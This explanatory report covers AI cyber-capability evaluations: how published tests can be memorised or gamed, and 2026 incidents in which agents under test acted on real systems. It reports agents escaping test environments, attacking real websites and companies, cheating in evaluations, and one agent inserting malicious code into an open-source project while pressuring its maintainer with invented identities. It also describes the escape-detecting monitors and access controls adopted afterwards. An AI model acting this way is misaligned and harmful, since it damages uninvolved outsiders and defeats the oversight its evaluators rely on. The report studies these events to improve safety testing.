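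Publishing a test gives developers something to train on. This is less of a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that gets better at writing exploits through practice is more dangerous, and its higher score is accurate. The score is misleading if the model has only memorised the answers. Training is a greater problem for tests of good behaviour, because a model could learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the test. OpenAI tried to avoid memorised answers by using recent flaws, and AISI keeps many of its tasks private, but both methods make the results harder for outsiders to check. A small set of recent flaws also gives an imprecise estimate of a model's ability. Even if a model solved all 20 flaws in OpenAI's internal benchmark, the 95% lower bound on its success rate would be 86% (0.05^(1/20)).

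Test scores can also exaggerate or understate the risk. To use a model as AISI did, a real attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain entry to a network and then avoid or outrun its security team. AISI lists these barriers in its account of Zero Energy, although Mathur doubts they would stop a serious attack. But a small budget can make a score too low. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can distort a score in either direction.

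These errors affect different conclusions, so they don't cancel out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task proves a system has at least that ability, but that it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings. A developer can therefore use a success to decide that a model has passed a threshold, but a government that wants to warn the public also needs evidence about real networks and attackers. Haigh's estimate of the risk to British company networks, for example, drew on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees.

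### When tests reached real systems

Good tests take a lot of work to build. AISI reported that its first sets of evaluations had taken thousands of hours. In July 2026, tests also caused problems for outsiders when AI agents under test acted on real systems. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to the internet and to other organisations' systems in three incidents during security evaluations. In a separate case, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a real website. OpenAI said the model had mistaken the site for part of the simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*.

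AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

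Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), accounting for 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one continuous effort and later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. This makes the gap between the models less informative than it looks. AISI cannot say how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

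AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. The institute, which was set up to track fast progress in AI, admitted that it had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes made by 1 October. AISI tightened control of internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test instead of granting by default. It also began to monitor evaluations while they run, and revised the design of the tests and their environments. It then resumed most of its evaluations.

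Anthropic had restarted sooner, announcing on 31 August that outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models had resumed after a pause of several weeks. It had also briefly paused its internal ones. Its new safeguard is a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

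The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the events a "serious reminder" of the risks and asked for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, as UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. In October a new US task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. AISI added simulations that measure how often a model attacks outsiders without being told to, which tests of ability alone don't measure. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

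The incidents do not refute the argument for tracking, since they revealed behaviour that developers would otherwise have discovered later, perhaps in a product. But the people whose systems the agents attacked had not agreed to take part, so testers have to take the risk to them into account. Tighter controls reduce that risk but make tests less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy offline and monitored the models' actions separately, which protected outsiders, but the models lacked the online tools and information that a real attacker would have.
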